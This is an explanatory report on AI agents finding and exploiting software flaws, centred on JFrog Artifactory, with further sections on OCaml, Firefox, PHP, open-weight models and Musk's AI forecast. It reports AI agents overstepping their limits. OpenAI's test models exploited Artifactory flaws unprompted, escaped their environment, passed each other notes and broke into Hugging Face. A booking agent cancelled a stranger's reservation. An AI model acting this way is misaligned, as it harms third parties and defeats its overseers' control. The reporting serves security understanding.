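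Rauch's practical point is that customers need to prepare for more flaws like this one if agents can find them, and that holds even if a person found this one by hand. But the evidence that agents can find such flaws has to come from other cases. The flaws that OpenAI's models found in July are much better evidence, because both OpenAI and JFrog have described them publicly.

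## Flaws that AI had already found in Artifactory

In May 2026, OpenAI began training and testing a research model that it did not plan to release. The tests included ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use software flaws on its own. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, on machines that it meant to keep off the internet but that could still get packages from a self-hosted Artifactory server. Although nobody at OpenAI had asked them to look for flaws in Artifactory, the models found previously unknown ones, used them to leave the test environment, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

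### What people contributed to the July finds

OpenAI's staff set the tasks and supplied the computers, but Artifactory was there to deliver packages, not to be attacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a warning that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is a stronger kind of discovery than one in which a person names the program to attack. Still, the models were taking tests that reward breaking into software, so they were already looking for flaws.

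It was also the work of more than one agent. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other notes and built on each other's discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model both took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and the unreleased model did most of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The evidence for this case is unusually good. OpenAI published an embarrassing account of its own failure and had the security company CrowdStrike help validate the investigation. JFrog, which had to fix the flaws, confirmed that OpenAI's models had found them and that it had not already known about them.

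The agents' discoveries did not help Artifactory's other users at first, because no person had reported them. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), two OpenAI researchers told the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI's research model first found and used an Artifactory flaw on 26 May. An internal team noticed some unapproved internet access that month, but the leaders who handled a later incident did not know how much the agents were doing. That incident began on 4 July, when the agents overloaded the Artifactory server and it stopped working. OpenAI had told JFrog about one flaw by 8 July, six weeks after the first discovery. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the rest of the agents' activity, and two days later it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

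### Eight flaws or nine

JFrog published its account on 27 July, along with 13 new advisories. The main fixed version was 7.161.15, and the company also released fixed versions for older release lines. JFrog had already protected its cloud servers.

Press accounts disagree about how many of the flaws OpenAI's models found. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted eight in JFrog's release notes for 7.161.15, and ToolsLib (2026) gives the same number. *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (Paganini, 2026) gives nine, as does the OECD entry that linked the flaws to Musk's warning.

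JFrog credits OpenAI with finding eight of the nine flaws it lists as fixed in version 7.161.15. The ninth is probably CVE-2026-65922, which the security company Oligo reported to JFrog on 25 June, according to *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026). The figure of nine therefore seems to include every flaw JFrog fixed in the release, whoever found it.

But OpenAI's models probably found more than eight flaws. The flaw that OpenAI reported by 8 July appears to be CVE-2026-65616, which JFrog also published on 27 July but had fixed in a different version. The agents also used CVE-2026-66384, which JFrog did not publish until 12 August.

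### A setting that most customers leave off

JFrog warns in its release notes that several of the July flaws, used together, could lead to a critical attack on servers with Anonymous Access turned on. This setting lets people use a server without logging in. ToolsLib notes that it is off by default and that JFrog advises against it on live systems.

The July flaws were therefore less dangerous to a typical customer than the 28 August flaw, which worked in the default configuration. JFrog rated eight of the 13 high severity, five medium and none critical. Customers who had left Anonymous Access off still had reason to upgrade, because an intruder with an ordinary account could use some of the flaws.

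The flaw CVE-2026-66384 entered the KEV catalog on 27 August with a score of only 5.3. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* reports that an attacker needs both an account and a particular configuration to use it. Many customers would therefore fix it last. Federal agencies had until 10 September to fix it, according to Knox Systems' *CVE-2026-66384* (2026).

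That listing came one day after OpenAI published its full technical report, which Knox Systems includes among the references for the flaw. According to a social media post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384*, the flaw was listed because OpenAI said its own agents had used it. If so, the "known exploitation" was by OpenAI's agents during the company's own tests, and the listing is not evidence that criminals were also using the flaw.

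### JFrog's case for fast fixes

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that AI models are becoming very good at finding zero-days, so fixing them quickly now matters more than anything else in security. The same models can help defenders, but only if software makers act at once. A maker that delays for weeks after a report gives attackers time to find the same flaw.

JFrog added in August that the whole chain of events had taken 3 million GPU hours, equivalent to running 10,000 of the chips used for AI models for twelve and a half days. JFrog does not explain how the figure was calculated. It includes the break-in at Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how much computing it took to find one Artifactory flaw. It suggests, though, that the July result took far more computing than most attackers had access to at the time.

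JFrog cites OpenAI as evidence of what fast fixing can achieve, saying it was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". JFrog does not say which event that was. The claim fits the July outage, since OpenAI opened an incident on 5 July and, according to Axios, had fixed the flaw the agents were using by 6 July. But the agents had been using Artifactory flaws since May, and they regained internet access on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server. A quick fix closes only the flaws that somebody has noticed, and these agents found others.

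JFrog seems to have worked quickly once it had the full set of reports. MITRE's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), the official record for one of the eight flaws, shows that its CVE number was reserved on 23 July, four days before the fix was announced. Some of JFrog's other fixes took much longer to reach every customer. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026), JFrog released a fix for CVE-2026-42018 on the 7.146 release line on 28 April but not on the 7.133 line until 12 August. For those 106 days, anyone who studied the newer version could have learned about a flaw that had no fix on the older line.

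JFrog's argument also favours its own cloud service, where JFrog can install fixes itself. The 28 August flaw still supports the argument, because cloud customers did not have to do anything about it.

### A four-hour search with Codex

The second case involved Codex, OpenAI's publicly available agent for writing and reading code. In August a researcher described on the Edra cybersecurity blog how Codex had found a complete attack on Artifactory in four hours. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) summarised the work on 17 August, less than two weeks before Rauch's post.

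The Edra researcher chose the target and took a prompt that another researcher, Adam Kues, had used to look for flaws in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. After replacing the name WordPress with JFrog Artifactory, the Edra researcher gave Codex the prompt and Artifactory's decompiled code. Software makers usually deliver programs in a compiled form that computers can run but people can barely read. A decompiler turns this back into an approximation of the source code. According to NetSPI, this works well for Artifactory because much of it is written in Java, whose compiled form keeps a lot of the original structure.

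Codex then searched the code, found several weaknesses and combined them in a way that would let someone without an account run code remotely on an Artifactory server.

The researcher contributed little, but Kues may have contributed more, because a prompt that had already worked on WordPress could contain a good deal of expert advice about how to search and how to check a finding. Still, the next person can easily reuse that expertise just by changing a name. PentesterLab asks how many people are already doing this without writing about it.

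PentesterLab's account leaves out how many earlier attempts had failed, whether the researcher corrected Codex during the run, and what the run cost. People are more likely to write about successful runs than failed ones, so one success in four hours doesn't mean a typical four-hour run would succeed. The four hours are also elapsed time, not computing effort, so they can't be compared directly with JFrog's 3 million GPU hours.

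### Whether Codex found CVE-2026-42016 and CVE-2026-42018

Codex probably found both of these flaws, but it was not the first to find either. PentesterLab's summary gives no CVE numbers, but one weakness it describes closely matches NetSPI's account of CVE-2026-42018. Another fits JFrog's description of CVE-2026-42016, although it could also be a different flaw from the July set. The two flaws give an intruder administrator rights, and Codex then went on to run programs on the server.

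JFrog reserved the CVE numbers for both flaws on 23 April, almost four months before PentesterLab's summary. It published CVE-2026-42016, which scored 8.1, on 27 July. The official record, MITRE's *Incorrect authorization validation of user token in JFrog Artifactory allows Privilege Escalation* (2026), names Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI as the finder. JFrog published CVE-2026-42018, which scored 7.5, on 12 August. The copy of its record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026) credits Daniil Vylegzhanin of NetSPI.

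Neither credit shows how much AI was involved. Kortchinsky works for OpenAI and may have used one of its models, but the record doesn't mention any. Any such model cannot have been the one behind the July incident, because OpenAI only started testing that one on 7 May, two weeks after JFrog reserved the number. NetSPI used Anthropic's Claude to navigate the decompiled code and said this made the research much faster, but Vylegzhanin's credit doesn't mention Claude.

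If Codex did find these flaws from the code alone, it rediscovered what experts had found months before. That is still a real test of ability, and it resembles the experiment that would show whether an agent could have found the 28 August flaw. It is less strict than that experiment, though, because advisories for at least one of the flaws were public before PentesterLab's article appeared, and it is unclear whether Codex could look anything up during its run.

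### Attacks on the two flaws

Together, the two flaws give a stranger control of a server, though neither does alone. They were scored separately, at 7.5 and 8.1, so a customer who looked only at the scores could miss that the pair led to the same result as the 9.8 flaw of 28 August.

Wiz saw attackers use the pair from 15 August to 8 September. The first attacks came three days after JFrog published CVE-2026-42018 and two days before PentesterLab's article. Some intruders created a new administrator account less than five minutes after first contact, which a script can do without AI.

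The Hacker News links the backdoors that Wiz found to attacks that used this pair of flaws. On servers taken over through the 28 August flaw, Wiz saw intruders read the system's configuration and, in several cases, steal a secret that Artifactory servers use to recognise each other.

The attack worked only on servers that had both flaws, so fixing either one was enough to stop it. The 7.146 and 7.161 release lines were never vulnerable to it, because CVE-2026-42016 affects only versions before 7.133.11. Smith reports Wiz's finding that 59% of scanned servers still had CVE-2026-42016 after six weeks. Those servers were all running versions older than 7.133.11, so many customers were at least one release line behind, rather than just a few weeks.

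CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalog on 11 September, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security noted the same day. The federal deadline for CVE-2026-42018 was 25 September, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026). Attackers had been using the pair for almost four weeks before the listing, compared with about two days for the 28 August flaw.

### The sets of flaws compared

JFrog published 43 Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 28 August, and news reports often treat separate sets of them as one. JFrog had already published the two flaws that Oligo described on 20 August, one in July and the other, CVE-2026-69106, on 12 August, but press coverage made them look new.

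| Set | Flaws | Known finders | Fix announced | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 13, including CVE-2026-42016 | OpenAI's models (at least eight), Kortchinsky of OpenAI (CVE-2026-42016), Oligo (CVE-2026-65922) | 27 July | OpenAI's agents from May; outside attackers used CVE-2026-42016 from 15 August |
| 12 August | 25, including CVE-2026-42018 and CVE-2026-66384 | NetSPI (two), Oligo (CVE-2026-69106), apparently OpenAI's agents (CVE-2026-66384) | 12 August, though one release line had the fix for CVE-2026-42018 on 28 April | Outside attackers used CVE-2026-42018 from 15 August; OpenAI's agents used CVE-2026-66384 |
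| 20 August | Two, both already in the sets above | Oligo | 27 July and 12 August | None reported |
| 25 August | Four | Not public | 25 August | None reported |
| 28 August | One, CVE-2026-82329 | Not public | 28 August | Outside attackers from 31 August |

The finders named in the table account for only about a third of the 43 flaws. JFrog's own staff may have found many of the others.

### How the two cases bear on Rauch's claim

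Rauch was right that AI agents could find serious flaws in software like Artifactory, and the July case had shown this a month before his post. The agents found previously unknown flaws without being told to look for them, and JFrog confirmed the result. That case alone might have meant little outside a few laboratories, since it took an unreleased model, weakened safeguards and a huge amount of computing. The Codex case matters more for ordinary companies because one person got a comparable result with a commercial tool and a borrowed prompt. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

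It is harder to draw conclusions from these cases about the 28 August flaw itself. OpenAI's agents had access to an Artifactory server for about two months, and that server probably had the flaw, since every release line JFrog supported did. The flaw was easy to exploit and would have made the agents administrators, yet OpenAI's technical report does not mention it. It seems that neither the Codex run nor NetSPI's researchers, who had Claude's help, found it.

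This is some evidence that the flaw was harder to notice than to use, but not strong evidence that agents couldn't have found it. OpenAI's agents were trying to complete their tests, so they had little reason to keep searching once they had something that worked. Codex may have stopped for the same reason. An agent told to search the whole program might have found the flaw, but nobody has published such a test.

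The cases also don't show that agents have replaced human researchers. Oligo reported its two flaws in June, before OpenAI had told JFrog about anything its agents had found. Vylegzhanin, using an AI model as a reading aid, found a flaw that outside attackers later used. No one has reported such attacks using the eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Both cases involve the same product and became known because they succeeded, so they can't show how often an agent would find flaws in other programs.

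## How well AI agents find flaws in other software

AI models have found previously unknown flaws in much of the software that computers and the internet depend on, so Artifactory is not a special case. The Hacker News (2026) listed some of the flaws that OpenAI's models had found by June, including 34 in the operating system FreeBSD, six in dnsmasq (a small program that many home routers run), and 15 exploitable ones in the Chrome and Safari browsers. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 23 years old. Anthropic counted more than 500 zero-days that Claude found in well-tested open-source software.

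Agents also find flaws while doing ordinary tasks. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI #181*, retells how an Australian asked an agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book weeks further ahead than the gym intended. When the man asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it found another flaw and cancelled a stranger's reservation. A person could have found both flaws years ago, but few people would have made the effort to get into a gym class.

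These finds show how widely AI can find flaws but, like the Artifactory cases, they give no success rate.

### A rumour of a flaw in OCaml

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor, helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he reported that his website began receiving probes about ten minutes after developers publicly shared a fix for an OCaml project so that others could discuss it. Probes are requests that test whether a server has a particular flaw. Developers usually discuss such a fix for several days and aim to release it within two weeks.

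Madhavapeddy then tried the same thing with AI agents, which found the flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, takes this to mean that open-source projects can no longer rely on embargoes, the agreements to keep a flaw secret until its fix is ready. The security writer Bruce Schneier similarly says in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) that a "mere rumor" is enough for an agent.

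The probes are good evidence that somebody automatically watches public code for security fixes. They are weaker evidence that AI was involved, since a simple script could send standard probes whenever a fix mentions a familiar kind of flaw. They also don't show that anyone broke in.

Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence of what agents can do, but it concerns one flaw, and the person running it knew the right answer. Someone who had only the rumour might have followed several false leads without realising it. The rumour also narrowed the search, so the test doesn't show that the agents would have found the flaw without a hint, which is the ability Rauch's claim depends on.

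Another maintainer's experience suggests that agents, or people using them, are also finding many flaws without a hint. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. Willison quotes him as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub, which hosts its code, in its first ten years, and more than 40 in the last month. About 75% of the recent reports, or roughly 30, contained something worth looking at.

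Craig-Wood blames AI for the surge, though the figures don't show how each sender found the flaw. Because of the surge, GitHub now takes three or four weeks to assign CVE numbers to rclone's flaws, up from two or three days, so Craig-Wood has to release fixes without them.

### Success rates, cost and human help

Firefox provides some of the better evidence of what AI adds to the search for flaws, because its maker, Mozilla, judges the reports and had counted the browser's flaws for years before AI models were good at finding them. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. People did part of the work. Anthropic says it sent Mozilla many reports and that Mozilla helped it understand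 which kinds of findings were worth sending.

Mozilla later gained access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate, although the April figure counts all security flaws fixed, including any found without AI. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change mainly to much more capable models and to engineers becoming much better at steering them, running them at scale and filtering out the noise. Someone with the same model but without those engineers would probably get worse results.

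False reports take up maintainers' time. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that many AI-generated reports have turned out to be minor problems or false alarms, which has made security researchers sceptical of them. At rclone, about a quarter of the reports identified no real problem, but Craig-Wood still had to spend time on each one. To address this, OpenAI says that security engineers in Patch the Planet, its programme for open-source projects, review what the models find before it reaches the maintainers.

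Outside judges can also make a result more convincing. OpenSSL, a free program, encrypts at least two thirds of the world's internet traffic, by industry estimates. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, an article by the people who ran the search, points out that OpenSSL's maintainers, who judged the findings, reject many reports and had no reason to be generous. The article is weaker evidence of how often such searches succeed, because the finders chose the target and reported their own success.

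In July 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave WordPress's source code to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. The model found a flaw and built a complete attack from it in just over ten hours, for about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. The attack worked on a default installation and didn't require an account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*.

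The researchers chose the target, specified the result they wanted and allowed the model up to four agents. They adapted their prompt from one OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem. The Edra researcher appears to have later reused their adapted prompt on Artifactory, so its success there may owe less to expert security advice than it first seemed. The $25 doesn't include the researchers' time or any earlier failed runs.

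Researchers can calculate a proper success rate only when they know the right answers in advance. CyberGym, a standard test, measures how well agents reproduce flaws that are already public, which is easier than finding new ones. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on it, and a version trained for security work scored 85.6%, according to SecurityWeek.

Turning a fix into a working attack is harder. In the Firefox test described earlier, Mythos Preview built attacks from eight of 18 fixes (44%). Anthropic also gave the model 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. The model still produced eight complete attacks (38%) that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic says that few people can work out what a fix changed in compiled software, and that this used to hold attackers back. Companies can therefore no longer count on much protection from keeping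 their source code private.

None of these percentages measures an agent's chance of finding an unknown flaw in a given program. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox or Artifactory contains, so nobody can calculate what share an agent missed.

### Who found the PHP flaws of October 2026

Nearly 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. Some website owners, including Wikipedia, took services offline until they had installed the fixes. The full headline of *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) credits AI with finding both flaws.

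OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* makes the narrower claim that the security firm Calif found one critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz independently discovered both flaws. However, Calif has said that another researcher originally discovered the flaw credited to it and developed an attack.

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that one of the two flaws had already come up in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in several years. PHP's security team couldn't agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking other software or slowing it down. The team also knew of no way to use the flaw for remote code execution, so the work repeatedly stalled. After Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026, fixing them became the team's top priority.

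For that flaw, AI seems to have helped show how dangerous a known problem was. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers, with AI help, turned a two-year-old flaw into working attacks in two weeks. This ability is still important because a team with hundreds of open problems has to decide which to fix first, and PHP's team had put this one off partly because it looked harmless.

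The PHP case also tests the idea that a rumour is enough. Many organisations knew about the flaws during the ten weeks between Calif's report and the fixes. Rumours appeared on social media two days before the fixes were released, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Other people then circulated attacks they said worked, but the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, found none that did. Wiz called the steps needed to exploit the flaws exceptionally complex, which may be why PHP's flaws stayed secret longer than OCaml's.

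EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, before the rumours began, but could not determine whether it would have worked on a real system. OpenAI's statement that AI found the flaws before attackers did is therefore probably right, but not certain.

### How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

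Most of the results above came from closed models, which run on their developers' servers. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. An open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are free to download. Anyone can run a copy in private and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have before attackers get similar abilities without restrictions.

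On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Its *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and of DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from tasks a data analyst could manage to tasks that need more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

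The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with a model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated network had no staff or software trying to stop the intruder, so even the better models might do worse against a well-defended company.

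Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The open-weight models were also cheaper, so an attacker who can afford many attempts may not need the best model. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Epoch's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year seems more reliable than a single benchmark score. Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already caught up. GLM-5.3 later scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and CyberGym tests only whether a model can reproduce known ones. GLM-5.3 trailed both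 closed models on a test of building attacks. The US government's CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models.

If that gap stays the same, open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, by about November. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and open-weight developers may take longer to match it. Even so, the OCaml case shows that some of this work doesn't require the strongest model. Claude Fable's refusal delayed Madhavapeddy only for as long as it took to switch to another model.

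### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The argument that attackers have the advantage depends mainly on how slowly people install fixes. Attackers were using the flaw of 28 August within days, and about half of the servers Wiz scanned still lacked the fix after two weeks. PHP is likely to be worse. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which used versions that no longer receive fixes. The security group Cisco Talos estimates that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never be fixed.

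AI makes this delay more dangerous. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that the gap between a flaw existing and an attacker being able to exploit it is "rapidly closing". A reader of Schneier's blog made the older argument that attackers need only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything.

Mozilla takes the opposite view in *The zero-days are numbered*, which says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". For years Mozilla thought it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw, so it tried to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Now it can search its code with the best models, often before an attacker sees that code, and fix the flaws it finds.

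This argument assumes that a program has a limited number of flaws and that defenders can find nearly all of them. Another reader of Schneier's blog asked how long a project would have to work on nothing but security before models stopped finding flaws faster than people could fix them. If the answer is a year or two, Mozilla is probably right. But every fix changes the code and can introduce a new flaw, and a stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. A good test would be to count the serious flaws each new model finds in Firefox, since the count should fall if Mozilla is right.

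Mozilla also has advantages that most defenders lack, including a paid security team, early access to Mythos Preview and a browser that updates itself. Madhavapeddy has said that the maintainers of small projects don't have access to the most capable models. But attackers can still exploit Mozilla's process, because fixes appear in Firefox's public code before users receive them. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

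OpenAI has offered a different reason for optimism, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. That may be true on average, but the same model took part in the Hugging Face break-in and built the complete attack on WordPress. OpenAI has since put a newer model, Astra, in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, as thezvi reported in August, so any advantage for defenders may be temporary.

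Defenders seem likely to gain where a well-funded software maker can search its code for flaws before attackers do and update its users' machines automatically, as JFrog can with its cloud service. Attackers have better prospects against self-hosted servers and old websites, at least for the next few years, because many get their fixes late or never.

### Proving that a program lacks certain flaws

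Defenders could do better than finding flaws one at a time by using formal verification. This means writing a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and having a computer check every step of the proof. A test tries only some inputs, but a proof covers every input it applies to, including ones no tester would think of.

These proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI may change this, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof a model writes and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so a wrong proof is very unlikely to get through. False reports, which take up so much of maintainers' time, are much less of a problem here.

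A proof covers only the stated property. If someone proved that a program never crashes with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, the program could still crash on larger inputs or contain other kinds of mistakes.

The security company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that, because AI models have become so good at mathematics, security may come to depend on proofs instead of on installing fixes quickly. Galois works on formal verification, so it stands to benefit. Somebody still has to decide what to prove, though. A proof about memory errors wouldn't have ruled out the Artifactory flaw of 28 August, which JFrog describes as a weakness in authentication. JFrog would have needed to state exactly who may become an administrator and under which settings, then prove that the program never lets anyone else become one. For a product with as many features as Artifactory,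 writing that statement correctly could be a large part of the work.

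## Musk's reply and the forecast for the end of 2027

Elon Musk made the forecast about eight hours after Rauch's post on the Artifactory flaw, in reply to a later remark by Rauch about AI in general.

### The order of the posts

According to the timestamps encoded in X post IDs, Rauch posted about the flaw at about 17:56 UTC on 30 August. At 01:52 UTC on 31 August, still Sunday evening in California, he remarked that people were running out of things AI cannot do. Musk posted his forecast two minutes later.

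Musk had probably joined the conversation before that. The Free Press Journal reports that he also recalled a remark by Google cofounder Larry Page about AI's aptitude for hacking. The newspaper doesn't quote this post or say when Musk wrote it, but a comment about hacking makes most sense as a reply to Rauch's post about the flaw. iProUP's headline, in which Musk warns that AI will hack better than any human expert, may paraphrase the same post.

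If that order is right, the conversation went from one flaw to hacking in general, and Rauch then extended it to everything AI can do. Musk added a standard and a date. The forecast doesn't mention Artifactory, so its connection with the flaw rests on the timing, the subject of hacking and iProUP's account of the background.

The forecast had 1.54 million views on X when the AI critic Gary Marcus copied it, more than four times the figure for Rauch's original post a few days earlier.

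### What the forecast covers

Musk wrote that AI "will be able to do anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)". He expected this "at a superhuman level by the end of next year", meaning the end of 2027.

A task is digital in this sense if its inputs and outputs are all data, as with a computer program, a tax return or a film script. "Shaping atoms" is Musk's phrase for physical work such as plumbing or nursing. Many jobs involve both. A chemist can design a molecule on a computer, but somebody still has to make and test it. AI could therefore meet the forecast without being able to do the chemist's whole job.

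"Anything" makes this a very strong claim, because a single digital task that people still do better would prove it wrong. The Free Press Journal softened it, writing that AI would "match or exceed" people in nearly every category of digital work. The newspaper also lists nine fields, including coding, legal work, accounting and customer support, but Musk's post names no professions, and the newspaper took the list from a summary circulating on X.

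Musk seems to have used "superhuman" to mean better than the best person, not just better than the average one. On 1 September he spoke by video to a G20 event in Asheville, North Carolina, and predicted that at some point in 2027 AI would be "Stockfish-level good" at software. Stockfish is a chess program that no human player can match. IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026) quotes his explanation that at that level "it is impossible for a human to compete in writing software with AI".

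Reports of the speech differ on how much else would reach that level. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* reports that Musk expects it for nearly all digital tasks by the end of 2027. Sina's *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (2026) reports that he predicted AI will do all digital work by then. "Nearly all" would be a much safer forecast because it allows for exceptions.

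The forecast is also harder to check than the comparison with chess suggests. Anyone can measure how much stronger Stockfish is than a grandmaster by looking at who wins, but there is no such result for a novel or a business strategy, so people could still be arguing in 2028 about whether Musk was right.

Musk was forecasting what AI will be able to do, and companies may adopt it slowly even if he is right. According to Sina, he told the G20 audience that AI chips would face an electricity shortfall of at least 15 gigawatts in 2027, so there might not be enough power to run such systems everywhere. He also didn't specify how reliable the AI would be. An AI that beats every expert once in twenty attempts would satisfy some readings of the forecast but be of little use to an accountant.

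### Musk's other forecasts

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI outperforms people at everything | About 2030 to 2040 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | AI with human-level cognitive abilities | 2026 |
| June 2026 | "Stockfish-level" coding and general computer use | End of 2026 |
| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
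| 1 September 2026 | "Stockfish-level" software writing | Some point in 2027 |
| Late September 2026 | AI beats "all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, describes Musk's dates as moving closer, while Marcus accuses him of pushing them back. Mehta is right about 2017 to 2024, when Musk brought the date forward by at least five years. Marcus is right about the period since then, when Musk has moved the date back almost as fast as time has passed. In April 2024 he predicted a major advance in about 20 months, and in August 2026 he predicted it in about 16.

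The clearest delay in Musk's forecasts concerns software. In June, according to Basenor's *Musk Predicts AI Will Hit Stockfish-Level Coding by End of 2026* (2026), Musk expected AI to reach Stockfish-level coding within the year. Eleven weeks later, he told the G20 event that AI would reach the same level in 2027.

The other forecasts are harder to compare because Musk changed the wording as well. "Smarter than any one human" is vague, but the August forecast at least excludes physical work and names a standard. One of his dates has hardly moved. In 2024 he expected AI to surpass all humans combined within five years, and in January 2026 he told an interviewer it would happen by 2030, as Fortune (2026) reports.

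In the September post, Musk was replying to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had predicted in 2021 that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called that timeline "conservative". However, Chollet was predicting that scientists would depend more on computing, which could happen without AI outperforming any of them. Musk's wording also left out the exception for physical work, and he extended his forecast to 2028. The extra year suggests that he was less sure of 2027 than his August post implied.

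### Marcus's criticism

Marcus (2026) replied to the forecast on 2 September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. He opens with a long quotation that he calls Musk's bold new prediction, then reveals that it dates from April 2024. He thinks Musk has simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no answer.

Marcus also accuses Musk of making forecasts that push up his companies' share prices, and most journalists of repeating them without checking his record. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) described that record when Musk made the earlier forecast. Musk had promised self-driving Teslas for years, planned flights to Mars by 2024 and delivered the Cybertruck more than two years late. At the time of that forecast, he was also seeking investors for his AI company, xAI.

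This record is a good reason not to believe a date just because Musk gives it, but it is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2027. Morris's examples involve vehicles, which the new forecast leaves out. The unanswered bets are also weak evidence, since Musk may ignore such offers whatever he believes.

Marcus's points about AI itself matter more. He argues that models still make things up and can't write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. At the end of 2024, he set out ten challenges for AI in an exchange with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count AI had solved virtually none of them. He also cites weak US productivity figures, but these are a poor guide to what the best models can do because they depend on how much people use AI and how well.

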